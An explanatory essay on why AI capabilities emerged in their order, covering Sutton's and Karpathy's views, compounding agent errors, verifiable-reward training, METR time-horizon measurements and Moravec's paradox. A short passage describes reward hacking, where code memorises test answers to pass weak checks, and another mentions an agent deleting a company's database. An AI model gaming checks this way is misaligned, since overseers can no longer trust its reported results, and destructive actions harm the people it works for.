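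Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the field began in the wrong place. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world after an action. He also says that the model has no goal, so no response is better than any other and the model cannot learn that a response was wrong. By contrast, an agent that learns from experience acts, observes the result, and gets a reward that marks the action as good or bad.

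Patel suggested that a system could learn by imitation until it sometimes succeeds, and then learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but objected based on the history of AI, which he summed up in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Methods that build in human knowledge tend to do well at first, and then lose to methods that make better use of more computation. He expects the same to happen to language models, because the supply of human text is finite and a system can always gather more experience.

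Patel also pointed to the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn the consequences of physical actions from experience.

*Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) concedes part of this. People shape every stage of today's models, from the text to the choice of practice tasks, so nobody has the pure learning method that Sutton wants. Karpathy doubts that one exists for the real world. The best-known success of this approach is AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go without any human games and outplayed AlphaGo, an earlier system that had started from them. But Go is a small, closed world with fixed rules. He thinks animals are a poor example too, because a newborn zebra can run within an hour and so clearly doesn't start from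 nothing. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give billions of weights a sensible starting point before reinforcement learning begins.

Patel later proposed a middle position on the Dwarkesh Podcast, describing imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. This fits the argument about dense feedback, since the two methods then differ mainly in how long feedback takes to arrive. It doesn't fully answer Sutton, because an agent's actions change what it sees next, whereas in pretraining the model's predictions don't affect the next token.

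### What later agents show

OpenAI returned to computer use in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, and codenamed that part of the project "World of Bits 2". This time the team started from a pretrained model. Issa Fulford, a team member, told The Decoder that the model has to manage a basic version of a task before reinforcement learning can help, as Karpathy's account would predict. She added that the practice data was tiny compared with the pretraining data.

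Much of the rest looks like what Sutton recommends. The team gave the model a set of tools without telling it when to use each one, rewarded it for good results, and let it experiment on hundreds of thousands of virtual computers.

The amount of computation had also grown since 2017, by a factor that another member of the team guessed at about 100,000, so the comparison is not a clean test. Even for an agent that clicked at random, 100,000 times as many attempts a second would cut the wait for a first reward on the strict version of the ten-step form from about 320 years to about 28 hours. Ten precise clicks on Universe's full screen would still take it hundreds of millions of years. OpenAI reported no agent trained from scratch with the computing power of 2025, so we don't know how far one would have got.

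The agents of 2026 strengthen the case for starting with language. They repair software, and GPT-6 Astra could steer a simulated robot through some household chores. Karpathy's explanation of the past has held up better than his forecast that agents would need about a decade to work as well as an employee or an intern. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that general replacements for workers were not coming in 2025, but objected that very good coding agents were "here already". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, accepted that the first attempts came too soon but argued that such abilities tend to follow quickly once the groundwork exists. Coding agents so far support his argument.

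None of this refutes Sutton's prediction about what will work best in the long run. Some developers are trying to address his complaint that models don't predict the consequences of their actions. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has proposed training agents to predict their tools' output as they practise, which would give them dense feedback about the world as well as about text. The company expects agents to learn faster this way, especially in areas that pretraining hardly covered, but this is still a hypothesis.

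Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his bitter lesson, because they used enormous computation but depend on a limited stock of human text. Javed doesn't object to pretraining. His and Sutton's main complaint is that a model's weights normally stop changing once it is released, so it can't keep learning from experience. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model with the company's methods from the start, rather than add them to an existing one.

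## Why reliable autonomous action took longer, and how far it has come

Starting from a language model gave agents enough competence to earn their first rewards, but it did not make them dependable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in early 2025 that agents almost always succeeded at tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes this to agents struggling to string many steps together, even though they usually had the knowledge for each one.

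### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of earlier steps, and one failed step makes the task fail. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0 | 69 steps |
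| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails most tasks that take 100 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes nine in ten. People would barely notice this difference in accuracy in a chat.

Each time developers cut an agent's error rate to a tenth, the agent can manage tasks about ten times as long. This may be why agents seemed to improve so suddenly. A model could get slightly more accurate with every release, with little effect on its conversation, until it was accurate enough to complete long tasks.

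The formula can underestimate an agent's success rate because it assumes that any mistake ruins the task. Programmers often make mistakes, but they fix most of them. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors before they matter. Only 0.1% of steps then fail for good, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Mistakes in some steps, such as sending an email or paying for a ticket, can't be repaired. If 20 of the 100 steps are like this, the agent finishes only about three tasks in four. Repairs also take extra steps, which can go wrong themselves.

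Most importantly, the agent has to notice the error. If it has read 4/6 as 4 June when the traveller meant 6 April, checking the booking against its own notes will not reveal the mistake. It needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the traveller's calendar.

Another remedy is to start the task again. Five independent attempts at a task with a 37% success rate have a 90% chance of at least one success. This works well for code and proofs, because a program can pick out the attempt that succeeded. It doesn't suit tasks like paying an invoice, where a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong place.

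### Training on work that a program can check

Developers improved both accuracy and repair by training models with verifiable rewards. In a typical exercise, the model gets a software project with a bug and tests that fail because of it. The model makes several attempts to fix the bug. After each attempt, a program runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't.

A common version of the method compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the two successes score +0.75 and the six failures score −0.25. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing, just like the agents trained from scratch, so developers choose tasks that the model can already solve some of the time.

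Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at whole tasks. Most code on the internet is finished work that shows little of the failed attempts that came before it. In training, an attempt that goes wrong but recovers still earns the full reward, so the model learns to recover more often.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a pretrained model by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers, without first showing it human examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its written reasoning also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps.

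The research group Epoch AI later found signs in three measures that AI progress had accelerated. All three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. Epoch AI warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

Even in programming, a large increase in reinforcement learning brought no sudden leap. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting agents to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by then. Agents had reached that success rate only on tasks of a little over two hours. Progress was still about 50% faster than its historical rate.

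Verifiable rewards fail when the check is weaker than the goal. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a program that has memorised the three answers will pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs in its own evaluations, and people then review them. Code can also pass every test and still be too muddled to maintain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

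### Tools, context and memory

Tools give an agent some of the outside evidence it needs to fix its mistakes. A program around the model, known as a scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. When the agent runs its code and gets an error message, it learns that something is wrong and often where. But a program can produce the wrong total without giving an error message. Tools also let mistakes have real effects, as happened at the company whose agent deleted its database.

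Long tasks produce long records of files, commands and error messages. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. GPT-3's was about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so the original instructions could drop out of view after a few pages. Leading models now accept around a million tokens. A longer window keeps the instructions in view, but also wrong guesses and abandoned plans, and models are more likely to miss a detail in a long text than in a short one.

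For work that outlasts the context window, agents keep notes in files and read them in a later session. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks notes could let agents complete much longer projects. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra observes that several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project of several years almost always consists of smaller ones. If agents could consistently finish 80-hour pieces, some of them could act as managers and assign the pieces to others. Agents are also cheap to run and patient enough to write far more documentation than any human team would.

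Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into separate parts will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. The most impressive long projects she lists (a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large game) had unusually precise specifications.

Notes can also mislead. If an agent records a guess as a fact, every later session starts from the mistake.

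Models were improving in all of these ways at once, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Together, these changes made agents far better at long tasks, and the best-known evidence comes from METR.

### Measuring agents by the length of the task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI systems in units of human working time. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

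*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR gets these figures. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software, each scored by a program. The shortest take seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled people typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two hours and eight hours average to four. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human results and used an expert's figure instead.

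METR then runs each AI on every task, usually six times, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the AI's chance of success. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A larger α means a more capable AI, and a larger β means that its chances fall faster as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

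METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply that β is about 0.57, so each doubling of a task's length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. The agent usually finishes several times faster, partly because it often writes code in one go. The human times come from people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often need less time.

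### Is the chance of failure constant?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute's worth of human work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

This is the formula for compounding error, with minutes in place of steps. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32T, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

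The predicted 80% horizon for GPT-5 is 44 minutes, but METR's figure is 25 minutes, or 0.18 of the model's 50% horizon. The earlier model o3 also falls short of the prediction, with an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, or 0.22 of its 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes.

| Task length | GPT-5's success by Ord's model | By METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 92% | 84% |
| 34 minutes | 84% | 76% |
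| 1 h 9 min | 71% | 64% |
| 2 h 17 min | 50% | 50% |
| 4 h 34 min | 25% | 36% |
| 9 h 8 min | 6% | 24% |

METR's curve is flatter. GPT-5 fails more short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and completes more long ones.

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. Suppose half of METR's tasks suit GPT-5, and it has a 50% success rate on 24-hour tasks in that group. In the other group, its success rate is already down to 50% on 35-minute tasks. If each group follows Ord's formula exactly, the average success rate is 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches both of METR's figures. The average falls quickly at first as GPT-5 fails more of the unsuitable tasks, then more slowly because it still completes most of the suitable ones.

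Matching two real numbers with two invented ones proves little, but the same example also correctly predicts the results of repeated runs. At a task length of 2 hours 17 minutes, this imaginary GPT-5 succeeds in 94% of its attempts at suitable tasks and 7% of its attempts at the others. Over six runs, it would pass every time on 34% of the tasks and fail every time on 33%. METR reports nearly the same pattern for the real GPT-5, which always passes about a third of tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always fails about a third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If every task followed one curve with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, at most about 7% of them would give the same result six times.

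Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When an AI attempted a task several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. A standard version of METR's curve predicts about 60% if the attempts are independent.

So Ord may be right that errors compound steadily within a task, even though his formula doesn't describe the average over many tasks. The difference affects how much retrying can improve reliability. Five more attempts at a task help if GPT-5 sometimes completes it, but they will probably all fail if it has failed every time so far.

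### From minutes to a working week

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes, and the best models of 2024 were still below an hour. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes, the example used in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. METR revised its chart in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

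| Model | When METR published the figure | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | tdo |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | tdo |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 50 min | AXRP |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h (5.3 to 66) | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 h (8.5 to 55) | METR |
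| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | Faisal |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They are wide because METR had few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks, only 19 took people more than eight hours, and only 5 were long enough to test a horizon of 16 hours. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The last row comes from a newer set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

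The growth has also sped up. ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November 2026 figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Horizons used to grow a little more than threefold a year and now grow tenfold.

Even people who follow these measurements closely have struggled to predict them. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, which is over two working weeks.

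A model's 50% time horizon is a poor guide to whether it can be left to work alone. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once but reliably solved only four. Horizons at higher reliability can only be estimated from how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If Astra's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, a 40-hour horizon at 50% means about seven hours at 80% and less than ten minutes at 99%.

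The last figure is very rough. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. But if the slope stays the same and horizons double every 3.6 months, agents' success rate on a task they complete half the time today will rise to 80% in about nine months and 99% in about two and a half years.

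### How well the horizons hold up

METR treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If the human times are wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a range of about 5 to 28 hours.

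The doubling time doesn't change if every human time is wrong by the same factor. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

METR also leaves out failed human attempts. Many of the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for professionals who already know the project, and nobody knows which of these opposite errors is larger.

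ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias in the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for other engineers. Horizons would then have grown even faster than the chart shows.

Nguyen and Fithian question what the growth means. They note that METR's formula assumes a straight-line relationship, in which each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced the line with a flexible curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI that can do a two-minute task can often do a half-hour one too. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted unseen results better than a standard model in all 12 tests.

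The early gains on the chart are therefore less impressive than they look, and the later gains mean more. Some of the apparent progress of models with horizons of a few minutes came from crossing a range where the tasks hardly got harder. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond 30 hours. METR's newest figures are in that range, and Faisal reports that most of the human times behind them are estimates.

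### Work that no program can check

A larger doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR chose tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and easy to score automatically. Most jobs involve other people, unstated expectations and results that can't be scored automatically. METR found in its first study that agents did worse on messier tasks.

METR tried to test some of this in its update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including two tests of judgement.

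In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Reinforcement learning has little feedback to use in designing evaluations or in philosophy. A program can check a thousand attempts to fix a bug within minutes. But a researcher may have to use an evaluation for months to find out whether it measures anything worthwhile, and philosophers often disagree about which arguments are good.

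Even so, models are getting better at this kind of work. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Opus 5.5's designs are still not good enough for METR's staff to use. METR doesn't yet have enough tests of judgement to estimate how fast models are improving at it.

Data from inside AI companies show a similar split. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running models after training). Both kinds of task are everyday work at the same company, and an average success rate would hide the difference between them.

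The writer and investor Ramez Naam compared such figures with METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He finds that estimates based on the chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal's account of the analysis, these horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the internal horizons have risen much more slowly than the chart predicts.

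The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. METR had not measured these models on its old tasks, so Naam's comparison relies on estimates from a different index of AI capability. Employees also choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may give it harder ones as it improves, which would keep the measured horizon short. Still, errors in the human times would explain a factor of two or three, not 33. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

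In OpenAI's figures, the curve is also much flatter for real work. Agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks have a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours. The 80% horizon is 16 minutes, a ratio of about 0.1, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5 on METR's tasks and 0.32 in Ord's model. Real work seems to mix easy and hard tasks even more than METR's collection does. An employee who wants dependable help will therefore gain more from knowing which kinds of task the agent can do than from keeping every task short.

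### Karpathy's "decade of agents"

In October 2025, when several AI companies were calling 2025 the year of agents, Karpathy told Patel that this would be the decade of agents. He said people did not yet employ agents as they would an intern because the agents weren't intelligent enough, were poor at using computers, and could not remember what someone had told them.

Eleven months later, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI was measuring its own system against its own goal, and a human intern would also have to handle badly defined tasks. But a system that can do a few days of a researcher's work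 is much closer to Karpathy's intern than he expected any system to be by 2026.

Part of his reasoning came from his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla. He told Patel that each "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work, and that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years. Even at a constant pace, such gains produce exponential growth in task length, because when errors compound, each nine lets an agent handle tasks about ten times as long. The tenfold annual growth in task length that METR currently reports corresponds to about one nine a year, roughly twice Tesla's pace.

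At that rate, agents would reach 99% reliability on day-long software tasks like METR's by the second half of 2028, well within a decade. GPT-5's curve implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute in August 2025. A full working day is about a thousand times as long, and the horizon would grow that much in three years at tenfold a year. The estimate depends on the least certain part of the curve and on growth continuing at its fastest rate so far, so it could easily be wrong by years.

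Karpathy's ten-year estimate remains plausible for work that depends on judgement, where the internal horizons are still measured in minutes and Naam finds them growing slowly. Released models also still don't learn as they work, which is the problem on Karpathy's list that has changed least. An agent told on Monday how to format a company's invoices has to look it up in its notes on Tuesday.

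## What predicts which capability comes next

Dense feedback explains why conversation came early, and compounding errors explain why dependable agents came later. Researchers worked out most of these explanations afterward. A rule that correctly predicted the order would be more useful, because people could prepare for the next capability.

Writers on AI have suggested at least six rules for predicting which capability comes next. A capability should come earlier if evolution has done little to perfect the skill in people, if training data is plentiful, if a program can check the results, if the tasks are short, if mistakes do little harm, or if companies expect to make a lot of money from it. The rule about evolution is the oldest and best known.

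### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. For example, a chess-playing robot has less trouble choosing a move than picking up a piece without knocking over another. Early AI researchers had worked on chess and logic because these seemed to need the most intelligence, but Moravec thought they had chosen the easier problem.

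Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the brain hold what he called a billion years of experience of surviving in the world. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People are so good at seeing that it feels effortless, but they are still beginners at algebra and find it hard.

Today "Moravec's paradox" usually refers to the broader claim that whatever people find hard is easy for machines, and the reverse. If that were true, we could predict the order of AI capabilities by listing tasks from hardest to easiest for people. But Moravec's examples also fit a weaker claim, that human difficulty and machine difficulty are mostly unrelated, in which case the list would not help predict the order.

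### Erdil's version of the argument

The age of an ability can't be the whole explanation, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil (2024) uses this example in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* to argue that Moravec's account is incomplete, and he bases a revised version on the size of the human genome.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If each one stores one byte, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. The brain therefore holds about 250,000 times as much information as the genome, so the genome can't specify the strength of each connection. It has room only for the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and people have to learn the rest during their lives.

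In machine-learning terms, evolution did not train the network. It shaped the design of the network and the way it trains.

Erdil then compares the brain with AI systems. He estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, or between 10²³ and 10²⁵ over a billion seconds, which is roughly the first 30 years of life. When he wrote, leading AI systems were already trained with at least that much computation and with far more data than a person ever sees. They were still worse than people at many things, so he concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for those things.

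He expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that are old and that strongly affected survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning is too new to meet the first. Communication is old, but selection for it was weak because an articulate animal gains little if others can't understand it.

The argument assumes that evolution keeps producing better designs over time. If it produced a nearly perfect eye early on, the next 100 million years would have added little. Erdil accepts that the evidence on this is not decisive.

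Erdil also offers a way to tell which skills evolution has worked on most. Strong selection makes people similar. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician can be ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best are ahead of everyone else, which makes walking look easy and mathematics look hard. Erdil's rule is that AI should automate a task earlier when the gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, is wider.

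Conversation doesn't fit this rule well. Almost everyone can hold a conversation and very few people can do research mathematics, so the rule predicts that AI would do mathematics first, but chatbots arrived about four years before the Riemann proof. Erdil explains this by adding a second factor, the amount of data. A language model reads far more text than any person could, which can make up for a worse algorithm. With both factors, the theory fits the record, but it is harder to refute, because when one factor predicts the wrong order, the other can be used to explain the error.

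### How his predictions have done

Erdil published a list of tasks in December 2024 and expected AI to partly or fully automate the first four groups below before the last.

| Task | Predicted | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and the reasoning parts of research | Early | AI has proved major theorems, but people still choose what to study |
| Software engineering | Early | Agents complete some week-long tasks |
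| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Erdil set no level to judge by |
| Parts of senior management | Early | Erdil set no level to judge by |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | Robots still struggle with towels and toys |

The first prediction did well. Besides the results on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts.

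In software, they cite the translation of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But this is not the same as doing a software engineer's job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Erdil's wording allowed for partial automation, so he can count software as a success, though a prediction of partial automation is easy to meet.

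Mathematics and software have both come before car repair, plumbing and surgery, so six of his pairs are right and none are wrong. But the three manual trades all depend on the same dexterity that robots lack, so the six pairs amount to little more than one correct prediction.

Erdil also had some evidence to go on, because in the month he published, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. Still, the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected robots to wire a house before AI could prove publishable theorems, and Erdil correctly predicted the opposite order.

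### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox was ever true. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it. A proper test would involve rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then checking whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. He sorts tasks into a grid to show why the usual examples can't replace such a test.

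| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both humans and computers, because programmers already solve them routinely. They also avoid tasks that are hard for both, because they make no progress on them. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as soccer and web search, which fit Moravec's paradox.

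This selection can make the paradox look strong even when human difficulty and machine difficulty are unrelated. Suppose each of the four boxes contains 100 tasks, so that there is no correlation between the two. If researchers discuss every task in the soccer and web-search boxes but only ten in each of the other two, the correlation between human and machine difficulty among the tasks they discuss is −0.82.

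The objection weakens Erdil's argument less than it weakens the popular version, because he compares jobs that people already do for pay. Those jobs include plumbing, whether or not AI researchers find it interesting.

Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox. When Moravec called reasoning easy for machines, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks and worked only in small worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about open-ended problems needs common sense, which believers in the paradox also consider hard for AI. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning can't be separated from the older abilities it depends on, and he describes reasoning that could replace experts in law or scientific research as "still very much unsolved".

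Mathematical results from 2026 are evidence against part of this. The rules for checking a proof are as strict as the rules of chess, but finding a proof is much more open-ended, because the useful next step may be an idea that nobody has had yet. Until November, the Riemann hypothesis belonged in the grid's box for tasks that are hard for both people and AI. That box evidently includes both tasks that AI will never do and tasks that it hasn't done yet, and the grid doesn't distinguish between them.

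Narayanan's case is stronger for law and much of science. He suggests that a lack of verifiers may limit AI reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each one. Lean can check millions of proofs quickly and accurately, but no program can mark legal arguments that way. The models did poorly on METR's tests of judgement, which no program could score, and this fits his suggestion well.

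Computer vision is his best evidence against the evolutionary rule. People cited it as a prime example of the paradox until object recognition in photographs improved dramatically around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but researchers had not yet run them on graphics chips. Sight is one of the oldest skills, yet machines learned to recognise objects roughly ten years before they could hold a conversation. Self-driving cars, which need fast and accurate perception, already carry passengers.

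Narayanan warns against taking comfort from the difficulty of robotics, because a breakthrough could come suddenly there too. No such breakthrough had reached ordinary homes by late 2026, as Figure's 56% success rate on three chores shows. But GPT-6 Astra can steer a simulated robot through chores, which suggests one way a breakthrough might happen.

### Testing the six rules

The table below rates six capabilities by each rule. The ratings are rough judgements. "Choosing research directions" means deciding which questions deserve months of work.

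| Capability | Arrival | Pressure from evolution | Training data | Automatic check | Task length | Tolerance for error | Commercial demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 2022 | Weak | Vast | None | Minutes | High | High |
| Coding | 2025–2026 | Weak | Large | Easy | Hours to days | Medium | High |
| Web tasks | Partly, by end of 2025 | Weak | Small | Partial | Minutes | Low | High |
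| Proof | 2026 | Weak | Small | Easy | Months or more | High | Low |
| Choosing research directions | Not yet | Weak | Small | None | Months or more | Medium | High |
| Household robotics | Not yet | Strong | Small | Partial | Minutes | Low | High |
| **Pairs right / wrong / tied** | | 4 / 0 / 9 | 9 / 0 / 4 | 6 / 4 / 3 | 6 / 3 / 4 | 8 / 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 / 9 |

Six capabilities make 15 pairs, but two pairs can't be scored. One is research directions and household robotics, because neither has arrived. The other is web tasks and proof, whose order is too close to call because it depends on how reliable an agent has to be. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, Epoch AI gives a best score of 72.6% at the end of 2025, which is useful but not dependable. In the remaining 13 pairs, a tie means the rule gives both capabilities the same rating and so makes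 no prediction.

The evolutionary rule is consistent with the order here, but it predicts only that household robotics comes late. It doesn't explain why conversation came before code, or code before proof. If image recognition were added to the list, the rule would order five pairs wrongly, because image recognition is an evolutionarily old skill that arrived before all the new ones.

The amount of good training data is the best single predictor of which capability comes next. It correctly puts conversation first and coding second, but it doesn't predict the order of the other four. As Erdil noted, there is little good data on research mathematics compared with software. There is little on housework either, yet AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before it could tidy a living room.

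Whether a capability can be checked automatically does separate those two. All four of the wrong predictions from this factor involve conversation, which came first even though no program can tell whether a conversation went well. If conversation is excluded, the predictions are correct for six pairs and wrong for none.

An early version of this rule appears in a 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne on which jobs computers could take over, which Erdil (2025) quotes in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best where people can easily measure and evaluate success. But they were thinking of programmers who write explicit rules for every situation, and Erdil counts their forecast as a failure because language models learned to do many things that nobody could write rules for. Easy checking turned out to matter later for a different reason,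 because it supplies rewards for reinforcement learning.

Task length predicts AI capabilities well within software, but poorly across different kinds of work. AI often fails a chore that takes a person steering a simulated robot about six minutes, yet in November 2026 it settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians since 1859. The best example Cotra could think of for a task that truly takes a year was a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

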